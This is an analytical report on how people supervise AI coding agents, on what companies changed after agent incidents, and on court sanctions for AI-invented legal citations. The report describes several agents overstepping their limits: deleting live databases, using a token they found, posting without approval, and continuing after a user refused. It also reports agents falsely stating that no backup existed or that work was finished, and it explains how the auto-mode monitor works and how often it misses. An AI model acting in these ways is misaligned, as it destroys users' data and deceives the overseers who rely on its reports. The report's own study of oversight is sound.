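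The companies that run agents could answer much of this question by comparing users' settings before and after an agent failed them, and by counting how many users never returned. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people supervise an agent, but it groups users by experience, not by whether the agent had failed them.

### Do experienced users still supervise?

In Anthropic's usage data, people with 750 Claude Code sessions use full auto-approve about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving each step in advance and instead watch for when they need to step in.

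The rise in auto-approve does not prove that individual users changed. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with auto-approve from the beginning, while more cautious users may have left or used the tool less. Anthropic notes that part of the rise may come from users adjusting the default settings to their taste.

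The rise in interruptions is also ambiguous. A user who approves every action can refuse one when the prompt appears, but a user on auto-approve has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore be replacing refusals. That would support Anthropic's view that supervision has changed form, but it would not mean that supervision has increased.

Users mostly interrupt agents to steer them towards the result they want. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, where 65% of the 203 developers surveyed had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive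 command. This steering is useful supervision but may do little to prevent a disaster.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. This suggests that experienced users had not simply changed their methods, since those who gave agents more autonomy would then have taken more care in other ways. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people with more experience of agents were no better at fixing hidden defects, although people with more programming skill were.

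*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes experienced developers who plan before they start an agent and then validate everything it produces. But care with the code may not extend to the actions an agent takes along the way, such as deleting files or reading passwords. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

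So the claim that people supervise differently is only partly right. They continue to check the quality of the work, but the evidence that they continue to guard against dangerous actions is weak. Few testers in Anthropic's own experiment refused a plainly dangerous command, which suggests that people do not stay on guard.

### How people decide what to permit

Knowing about other people's incidents does not seem to make developers much more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those aware of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve. The survey cannot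 show which came first, and careless approval may itself lead people to discover problems. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical or medical harm also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than others did.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, by contrast, people who had only imagined a failure were more cautious than those who had experienced one. One explanation is that a vivid scenario affects what people say they would do, but after dozens of prompts in a day they act out of habit.

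Some software practitioners have become more careful with agents, and others less careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee had become more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents. Another had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing the same kinds of request. Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and read none of the code. In the survey, about a third of those who answered the questions on permissions admitted that they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher.

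Firm limits may last longer than general watchfulness. About 62% of respondents said they would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. A person can make such a rule once and build it into the agent's settings, so it doesn't depend on reading each prompt. But these are stated intentions, and people may have set the limits before anything went wrong. An agent may also find a way around them. The interviewee who had read the horror stories once refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

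Settings can also preserve a user's decision to loosen limits on an agent. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything, and the share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A user who clicks "don't ask again" may give an agent more autonomy than they take back after a frightening incident, unless the incident also prompts them to review their settings.

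### Could people safely delegate more?

Anthropic claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, some of the remaining caution is unnecessary. One of its arguments is that the longest stretches of unsupervised work grew smoothly, when they should have jumped with each new model if the models' ability had been the constraint. The smooth growth suggests that users' habits were limiting autonomy. But it does not show that those habits were wrong, since growth would also be smooth if people were gradually learning what an agent can do safely.

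Anthropic's safety data offer some support. Among sessions that its monitoring had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those where an automated check replaced the approval prompts. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result also supports using the automated check, not letting the model work with no check at all.

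Other evidence suggests agents are not yet reliable enough for a general loosening of limits. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw an agent report that it had finished when parts were missing or broken. Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often overall between 2024 and 2026, but that a growing share of their objections concerned agents breaking instructions or falsely reporting progress. These faults are a bigger problem when nobody is watching, because the user relies on the agent to follow instructions and report honestly what it did.

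Even if people on average give agents less autonomy than they can handle, there could still be a lot of over-delegation. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while differences between activities, such as testing or security work, explained 2%. If an agent's freedom depends more on who is using it than on what it is doing, some people will restrict it on harmless tasks while others give it too much freedom on dangerous ones. There may be the same mismatch in Anthropic's data on business customers, where a person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

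When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, two-thirds of the answers mentioned reliability. But 59% mentioned firmer limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its actions.

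## What do companies change after an AI agent destroys data or causes an outage?

After a failure, individual users mostly rewrite an agent's instructions or watch it more closely. Companies can take firmer action because they control the databases, passwords and permissions the agent uses. Four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 show how firmly they act. Replit's agent deleted a customer's live data, Amazon's agent Kiro played a disputed part in an outage, an agent at Meta gave advice that exposed internal data, and an agent working for PocketOS, a small company, deleted the company's database.

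The companies responded in three ways. Some restricted the agent by removing a permission or requiring someone's approval. Others limited the damage, for example by keeping deleted data for two days so that people can restore it. Some blamed the person using the agent, which on its own does not stop the agent from doing the same thing again. Amazon blamed the user but also added a restriction.

### Replit

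Replit sells an AI agent that builds apps from users' descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing it in a 12-day experiment when the agent deleted his app's live data against his instructions. According to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, the agent could do this because Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that no backup existed. The app was only a demo, but he lost around 100 hours of work.

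In a post that NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible." He announced that Replit had begun to separate test and live databases automatically. He also promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit would add a planning mode that let users discuss an app without the agent changing its code. SaaStr reported that these announcements came within 72 hours. It also reported that the agent could not have guided a user through a recovery because it lacked access to Replit's documentation on backups.

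Replit has kept its development and production databases separate for more than a year. According to its guide *Development and production databases*, current in late 2026, the agent can read a copy of an app's live database but cannot change the live database itself. This limit does not depend on the agent following an instruction.

The split between test and live databases took a long time to reach every customer. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it as standard for new apps, but older apps moved more slowly. Replit did not shut down one group of old databases, which copied apps had shared with the originals, until June 2026, and it warns that some apps may still keep test and live data together. The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it removes a column from the test database, the same change reaches the live one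 when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and asks the user to approve them, so the protection at that point again depends on the user reading a prompt.

Meanwhile Replit gave the agent much more freedom in other respects. In September 2025, less than two months after the deletion, Replit (2025) launched Agent 3, which could work alone for up to 200 minutes and build other agents that run on a schedule. In a post quoted by TestingCatalog, Masad advertised it as "10× more autonomous" and as software's "Full Self-Driving" moment. The agent had permanently lost the power that caused the harm, but measuring autonomy by how long it works alone would not show this effect of the incident.

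### Amazon and Kiro

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage in Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused it. According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working in, and an AWS employee said engineers had let it resolve an issue "without intervention". The outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

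Amazon disputes this account. In a public statement, it blamed the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Employees had told the newspaper about an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim of a second event "entirely false". It called the December incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and told the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

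That distinction is hard to maintain. Permissions largely determine what an agent can do without asking, so an agent that runs with an engineer's overly broad permissions has too much autonomy. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but broad permissions explain only why the deletion was possible, not why nobody reviewed it first. The anonymous employee's account fits the facts better on that point.

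Amazon tightened its rules anyway. The only new safeguard it named is mandatory peer review for production access, which means a colleague must approve access to live systems. This limits both people and agents. A colleague reviewing a single access request may also pay more attention than a user who is asked to approve every command. But because the rule is internal, outsiders cannot check whether Amazon still enforces it.

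Amazon's later incidents show how difficult such checks can be. In March 2026 its shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays two news reports about internal documents. According to the Financial Times, a document prepared for a meeting on the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. According to CNBC, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store. Fortune (2026) also covered a reported rule requiring senior engineers to approve junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes.

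Amazon again gives a different account. It acknowledges that in one of the incidents, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance, but it denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. If the reported sign-off rule exists, Amazon could drop it without outsiders noticing, because the company has never acknowledged it.

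Amazon also had reasons to relax any checks it added. Its leaders had set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week. The company also laid off about 30,000 corporate employees between October 2025 and January 2026, and reviews take up the remaining employees' time.

By August 2026, an agent was helping to handle live incidents at AWS. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that the agent diagnosed in under 14 minutes, after which an engineer read the diagnosis and chose what to do. Of the agent's actions, 96.9% only read information, and the team can require approval for the rest. This is much more careful than letting an agent repair a live system by itself, though Somarouthu's team is only one of many at Amazon.

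The products AWS offers customers have become more autonomous. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system, also from August, that lets several agents continue incident investigations and migrations "without active supervision". A migration moves data or software to a new system, so a mistake in one can do far more harm than a wrong diagnosis. In December 2026, a year after the outage, the trade press ran Doerrfeld's (2026) interview about the Kiro team under the headline *One engineer, 50 agents*. These examples suggest that the outage did little to reduce Amazon's enthusiasm for delegating work to agents, though they don't prove that the company dropped its peer review.

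### Meta

In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours some staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

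The Information, which broke the story, described a "rogue AI agent" that took action without approval. But Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton, quoted in The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that nobody had mishandled user data. Clayton added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that the exposure would not have happened if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks".

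Clayton is right that a person, not the agent, changed people's access. That person could have tested the advice first. But the incident also required the agent to publicly post an answer meant for a single engineer, which the statement does not address. That was a failure of an approval step, and Meta could have prevented it by blocking the agent from posting until its user confirmed.

According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the incident led to a security review. Meta resolved the exposure, but Clayton mentioned no new limit on the agent in the statement The Verge quoted, so there is no announced restriction to track over time. Of the four cases, this is the one most plainly blamed on the user and the one with the least sign of lasting change.

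### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the company's live database. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, blamed Cursor, the hosting company Railway, and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it".

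In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found a token on the user's computer. A token works like a password for software, and this one gave access to everything in PocketOS's account. The agent used it to send a delete command to Railway's programming interface, or API. The agent treated the deletion, which nobody had requested, as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

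Railway's API deleted the data immediately, whereas a customer who deleted it through the website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The deletion also made the backups appear to be gone, but Railway kept other backups elsewhere and later recovered all of the data.

Railway accepted part of the blame. Narrower tokens were available, but Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced one with too much access. Within days, the company changed the API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, during which people can undo it. It also delayed the deletion of backups. It promised only to review how it presents the token options, so it has not finished the change that would have limited what an agent can reach. The delay on deletions cannot pass the one-year test before April 2027.

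None of these changes restrict Cursor's agent, which Railway does not control. An agent that finds an overly broad token can still use it to do other harm, such as copying customers' data to the wrong place.

### Why a way to undo mistakes can increase autonomy

Railway's response also shows how limiting the damage can make it reasonable to give agents more freedom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent saves its user $20 on each task but occasionally deletes a database, which costs $50,000. The agent is worth using only if this happens less than once in 2,500 tasks. If the user can undo the deletion, and each mistake costs only $500 in lost time, the agent is worth using as long as it happens less than once in 25 tasks. The user can then tolerate a hundred times as many mistakes, even though the agent is no more reliable.

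Railway seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Abdelwahab summarises the company's approach as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast, and in the same post promotes several ways for agents to manage customers' systems. Railway wants its platform to suit people who let an agent do most of the work.

This is a tightening by the definition used here, since an agent can no longer destroy data irreversibly in a single step. It may also reduce over-delegation, because the same agent is now safer to use for the same job. But it could easily fail the test of whether autonomy ends up lower than it would have been without the incident, because customers who know they can recover their data have less reason to limit what they delegate.

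The protection also has gaps. A 48-hour delay only helps if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. PocketOS noticed quickly because its customers could not run their businesses, but the loss of an old archive might go unseen for months. A delay also could not have undone the exposure at Meta, since nobody can make an employee forget what they have read. Companies that add an undo function may become less careful about harms it cannot reverse.

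### Did Anthropic loosen its supervision of Claude Code?

Anthropic has gone furthest in removing approval steps from a widely used agent. In March 2026 it introduced auto mode for Claude Code, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as the reason. Users were accepting 93% of prompts at the time, and their main alternative to approving actions themselves was a setting that removed every check. By August, the acceptance rate had reached 97%.

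Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents went too far, and these cases influenced what the new check blocks. In one, an agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. The new check then allowed Anthropic to remove a person from most decisions.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check. The second model checks riskier actions, such as most commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve an action. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks the actions it flags. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

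Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

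Whether auto mode relaxes supervision depends on what the user was doing before. It adds a check for people who had switched off the prompts, and it temporarily disables the very broad permissions that many users had granted. Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression" for people who read each command carefully.

Most users probably resemble neither group, and for them the experiment with 1,053 paid testers is the best guide. The automated check alone would have stopped 937 dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more. People guarding their own code might refuse more dangerous commands, but they would have to do much better than the testers for their approval to add much protection.

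Auto mode also lets an agent work longer without interruption, so the agent may attempt more dangerous actions. But the testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did, so an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before auto mode let more through than the testers did. On this evidence, auto mode improves supervision for the typical user, even though it increases the agent's autonomy.

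Anthropic's advice about where to use auto mode has clearly loosened. At launch, auto mode was a research preview that users had to turn on, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended running it in isolated environments, where a mistake cannot reach anything important. Five months later, Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team subscribers, and its only advice was to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October, it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic had improved the check in the meantime, so some relaxation was justified. But a default also applies to people who never read the advice, including those who keep a token with excessive permissions on their computer.

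### Did other companies learn from these incidents?

The PocketOS deletion suggests that companies are slow to learn from each other's incidents. Replit had learned in July 2025 that an agent doing test work should not be able to change live data. Nine months later, a different agent, also doing test work, deleted PocketOS's live database. Railway offered separate environments for testing and live use, but an account-wide token worked in both.

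When Anthropic explained auto mode in March 2026, its examples of what the system should block included an agent that searches a computer for login tokens after failing to get access. A month later, an agent running one of Anthropic's models at PocketOS used a token it had found on its user's machine. Auto mode protects people who use Claude Code, but this agent was running in Cursor. A safeguard in one company's product does not automatically apply when another company's product uses the same model.

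Lessons can also fail to spread within a company. Railway had already built a 48-hour delay into its website but not its API. At Meta, the forum incident came about a month after Summer Yue's agent deleted her email, and in both cases an agent acted without the approval its user expected. The two cases are only loosely comparable, since Yue was using a public tool on her own inbox.

Information Age reported a similar recent accident, in which Claude Code deleted a critical database after misinterpreting a command. It also described a two-week experiment led by researchers at Northeastern University, in which someone asked an OpenClaw agent to delete one confidential email. The agent couldn't delete a single message, so it reset the entire email program. In much the same way, Kiro reportedly deleted an environment in order to repair it.

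A list of accidents cannot show how many companies learned from earlier ones, because a company that separated its databases after reading about Replit would have had no deletion to report. Some lessons do seem to have reached the products companies buy. RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), an interview made with AWS, describes permissions that distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, and isolated accounts where agents can work without reaching live systems. With such permissions, a company could let an engineer delete a database but block the engineer's agent from doing so. This addresses the weakness that Amazon blamed for the Kiro outage, although the interview does not establish that the outage prompted these permissions.

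Such tools only help customers who use them. PocketOS could have used a narrower token but did not. Replit's change reached more customers because it became the default for new apps.

### Surveys of companies

The four cases may not be typical, because they involve prominent companies or unusually public complaints. A good survey would ask companies that had an incident whether they restricted or withdrew the agent, and whether the restriction was still in place a year later. The Cloud Security Alliance survey paid for by Zenity measured how often agents exceeded their permissions, which doesn't show whether companies restricted them afterward.

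Another survey, of 2,000 decision-makers at organisations that use AI, suggests there is pressure in the opposite direction. Information Age reported that 90% of organisations were pressing their IT staff to relax security controls so that agents could work unimpeded. The survey came from Delinea, which sells software for controlling access to company systems and so benefits from the impression that controls are too weak. Still, such pressure would help explain why restrictions wear off, since they continue to inconvenience staff every day after the accident that prompted them.

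Delinea also asked whether organisations could explain what their non-human accounts (logins used by software) had done with privileged access. In Australia, 59% of respondents said they always or often could, compared with 68% in Britain and 69% in the United States. A company that cannot reconstruct what its agent did will struggle to work out which permission to remove.

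## Have court sanctions stopped lawyers from filing unchecked AI text?

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has kept the limits it set after an accident. Courts penalize lawyers in public, so AI-written court filings are a clearer test of whether punishment makes people more careful. When a lawyer asks a chatbot for supporting cases, it sometimes invents (or "hallucinates") them, including their names, reference numbers and quotations. Filing such cases without looking them up is over-delegation, even though the chatbot only writes text and a person submits it. The opposing side can discover the error by searching for the case, the signature identifies who is responsible, and the judge explains the penalty in a published order.

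### From fines to suspensions

The first famous penalty came in June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata was suing the airline over a knee injury, and his lawyers cited several cases that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, testified that he had searched for one of the cases without success but had never imagined that ChatGPT could invent one. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document without reading any of the cases. Judge Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

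The lawyers had kept defending the cases after Avianca and the court questioned them, and Castel wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done. Later courts also punished concealment. In November 2023 a Colorado lawyer who had blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Courts imposed severe discipline from the first year, but partly for lying about the error.

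By 2025 some judges had decided that fines were too weak. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, Butler Snow lawyers defending the former head of Alabama's prisons had filed two motions containing five false citations. A partner, Matthew Reeves, had taken them from ChatGPT. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, which can discipline them. She noted that a fine has little effect when the client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer anyway, as an Alabama government agency had done here. This counts against the view that clients will curb unchecked AI use by leaving lawyers who file it.

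Courts imposed harsher penalties in 2026. In June, a federal appeals court fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The same month, a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a fee dispute in which both sides had cited invented cases, and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. A New York lawyer's false citations had already led the judge to end the case, and in October the lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

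Courts also continued to impose light penalties. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose penalty was a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course. Vaquill examined 587 American entries involving lawyers in a public database of such cases. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000, less than the fine in Mata, even though some payments included the other side's legal fees. There is little sign that the typical penalty has become harsher, although the harshest ones have.

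### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025. *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Some entries record only a warning.

The database held 129 cases in spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, as Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports. About 1,390 of these date from 2026, compared with roughly 940 from all earlier years. Most American entries involve people who represent themselves, whom the threat of professional discipline cannot reach. Vaquill's count of the American entries that involve lawyers is a better guide to the effect of sanctions:

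| Year | US entries involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 460, a little over twice the 2025 figure. The number grew fifteenfold in 2025, though some of that jump may reflect the start of systematic collection that year.

The worldwide count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this decline will probably disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of these predate the fourth quarter, which has only 117 entries in total. Courts also take time to rule, so a decision in autumn may concern a document filed in spring.

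Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, not to sanctions. The evidence from earlier models is mixed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks. The share of hallucinated citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They tested no model released in 2026, so Charlotin could still be right about this year.

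The errors are also becoming harder to spot. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, observed that they are now often false quotations or legal claims attributed to real cases, which a search for the case name will not expose. The number of recorded cases could therefore fall because courts are missing more of the errors.

### The missing denominator

Manasco thought the number of cases showed that earlier penalties had failed. Yellowhammer News' *Federal judge issues scathing order against three Alabama attorneys* quotes her as writing that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She may be right that the penalties failed, but the number of cases does not prove it. To tell whether lawyers have become more careful, one would need to know what share of AI-assisted filings go unchecked, and nobody knows how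 many filings are AI-assisted or how many of those go unchecked.

The following example uses invented numbers:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share that nobody checks | 40% | 20% |
| Share of unchecked filings with a fake citation | 5% | 5% |
| Filings with a fake citation | 200 | 500 |
| Share of these that courts notice and record | 25% | 30% |
| Recorded cases | 50 | 150 |

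For example, recorded cases could triple even as lawyers become more careful and the share of AI-assisted filings with a fake citation falls from 2% to 1%. Sanctions could then be working well even though judges see more fake cases every month.

The example also shows why a fall in the rate, or even the count, of filings with fake citations would not prove that sanctions have made lawyers check more. Suppose that lawyers still leave 40% of filings unchecked in the second year, but better models halve the share of unchecked filings with a fake citation, from 5% to 2.5%. The last three rows would stay the same, even though lawyers were checking no more than before.

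Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) estimates how common the problem is by comparing about 955 documented cases with the roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. But Clio sells software to law firms, and the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, so the rate is a poor measure of the risk when someone does.

There is better evidence of growth in AI-assisted filing among people without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that the share filed by people representing themselves rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. The paper also tested for signs of AI drafting in two large categories of case, using only complaints that were not on a standard court form. After subtracting the share that the same test would have flagged before ChatGPT,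 13.9% of the newer complaints looked AI-written. These complaints also contained more citations, which gave the AI more chances to invent one. The number of AI-assisted filings must have grown considerably in this group. Lawyers probably use AI more as well, but there is no comparable estimate for them.

Detection has changed too. Patrice (2026) points out on the legal news site Above the Law that after a firm's first incident, its opponents have every reason to examine each citation it files. The records are still incomplete, like those in the broader incident databases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June 2026, when Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, the legal research service Lexis had attached warnings to 889 decisions and its rival Westlaw to 797. It also describes a more basic problem: a case becomes visible only if someone is caught and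 the court reports it.

A random sample of lawyers' filings from each year would help answer this question more than a longer list of sanctions would. Researchers could check every citation in the sample and estimate how common fake ones are, including those no judge noticed. If fake citations became rarer, the cause could be more careful lawyers or better models, so researchers would also have to ask the lawyers what they had checked.

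### Lawyers who had been warned

Individual cases can at least show whether a warning was enough to make a particular lawyer check, and often it was not. Reeves admitted at his hearing that he knew Butler Snow restricted the use of AI and that he had broken the policy. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that the firm had warned its lawyers repeatedly.

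Personal penalties do not always stop lawyers from repeating the offense. A court fined Raja Rajan, a New Jersey lawyer, $2,500 for fake citations, and a later order fined him $5,000 for doing it again. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* reports that Rajan asked for a penalty of $950 because he had already paid more than $73,500 in sanctions. The judge refused and said Rajan had offered no valid reason for not checking the citations.

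Other lawyers repeated the mistake before their first case was over. According to the National Law Review, one filed new false citations a few days before a hearing where he had to explain the old ones. The New York State Bar Association's guide *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a New York case in which more than half of the fabricated cases were submitted after the problem had been discovered.

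These stories show that sanctions don't stop every lawyer. They don't show how often sanctions work, because a lawyer who is fined and then checks every citation never appears in the database again. The fifteenfold rise in 2025 makes it unlikely that the publicity around Mata was enough to deter the profession as a whole. In February 2026, Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse despite news coverage, training courses and appeals from judges.

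Lack of time is one explanation, and Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers offered it as an excuse. Another is trust between colleagues. LoDuca relied on a man he had worked with for more than 25 years. In the Alabama case, William Cranford, the lawyer who filed the motions, checked Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors but did not look up the citations. He said he did not usually check citations his supervisors added and had not known these came from ChatGPT. A lawyer in that position may have heard about AI's mistakes and still see no reason to check the citations, because the text seems to come from an experienced colleague.

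### Which rules lasted

Many courts have responded with general rules as well as individual penalties. American judges had issued more than 100 orders on AI by 2025, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Some orders banned AI-generated filings, while others required lawyers to disclose their use of AI. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advises lawyers to verify AI output and tells managers to set clear policies for their firms.

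Newer rules focus on accuracy. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require every filing to include verification that its legal authorities exist and its citations are accurate. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that California requires its courts to adopt AI policies that address invented material, and that Texas and the State Bar of California have proposed new verification duties for lawyers.

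The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, made the clearest retreat. After Mata, it proposed that everyone filing a document certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text. Many of the thirteen comments it received called the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had a duty to be accurate. The court concluded that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct, so it dropped the proposal and posted a reminder of lawyers' duty to be accurate on its website. In Fletcher, the same court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. It is impossible to know whether the certificate would have made her check the brief, but she would have had to make a specific false statement to file it unchecked.

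Dropping the certificate left the underlying limit in place. Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, under which Castel fined Mata's lawyers, has long made lawyers responsible for what they sign, and it doesn't have to be renewed when a new model comes out. This duty easily passes the test of lasting a year. Orders by individual judges are less certain to last, and the number issued does not show how many judges still enforce them.

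Law firms have added their own rules. Schwartz and LoDuca's firm arranged compulsory AI training and paid for wider access to a legal database. Manasco gave other firms a reason to do the same when she spared Butler Snow itself, writing that the firm had "acted reasonably" to prevent the misconduct (ABA Journal, *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*). A firm may therefore keep its policy for years as protection from sanctions, even if busy partners ignore it.

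### What the sanctions restrict

Apart from the outright bans, these measures don't limit how much lawyers can use AI. Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about getting help from a reliable AI tool, and the Fifth Circuit accepted that AI can be useful in legal work. The courts object to lawyers filing AI output without checking it.

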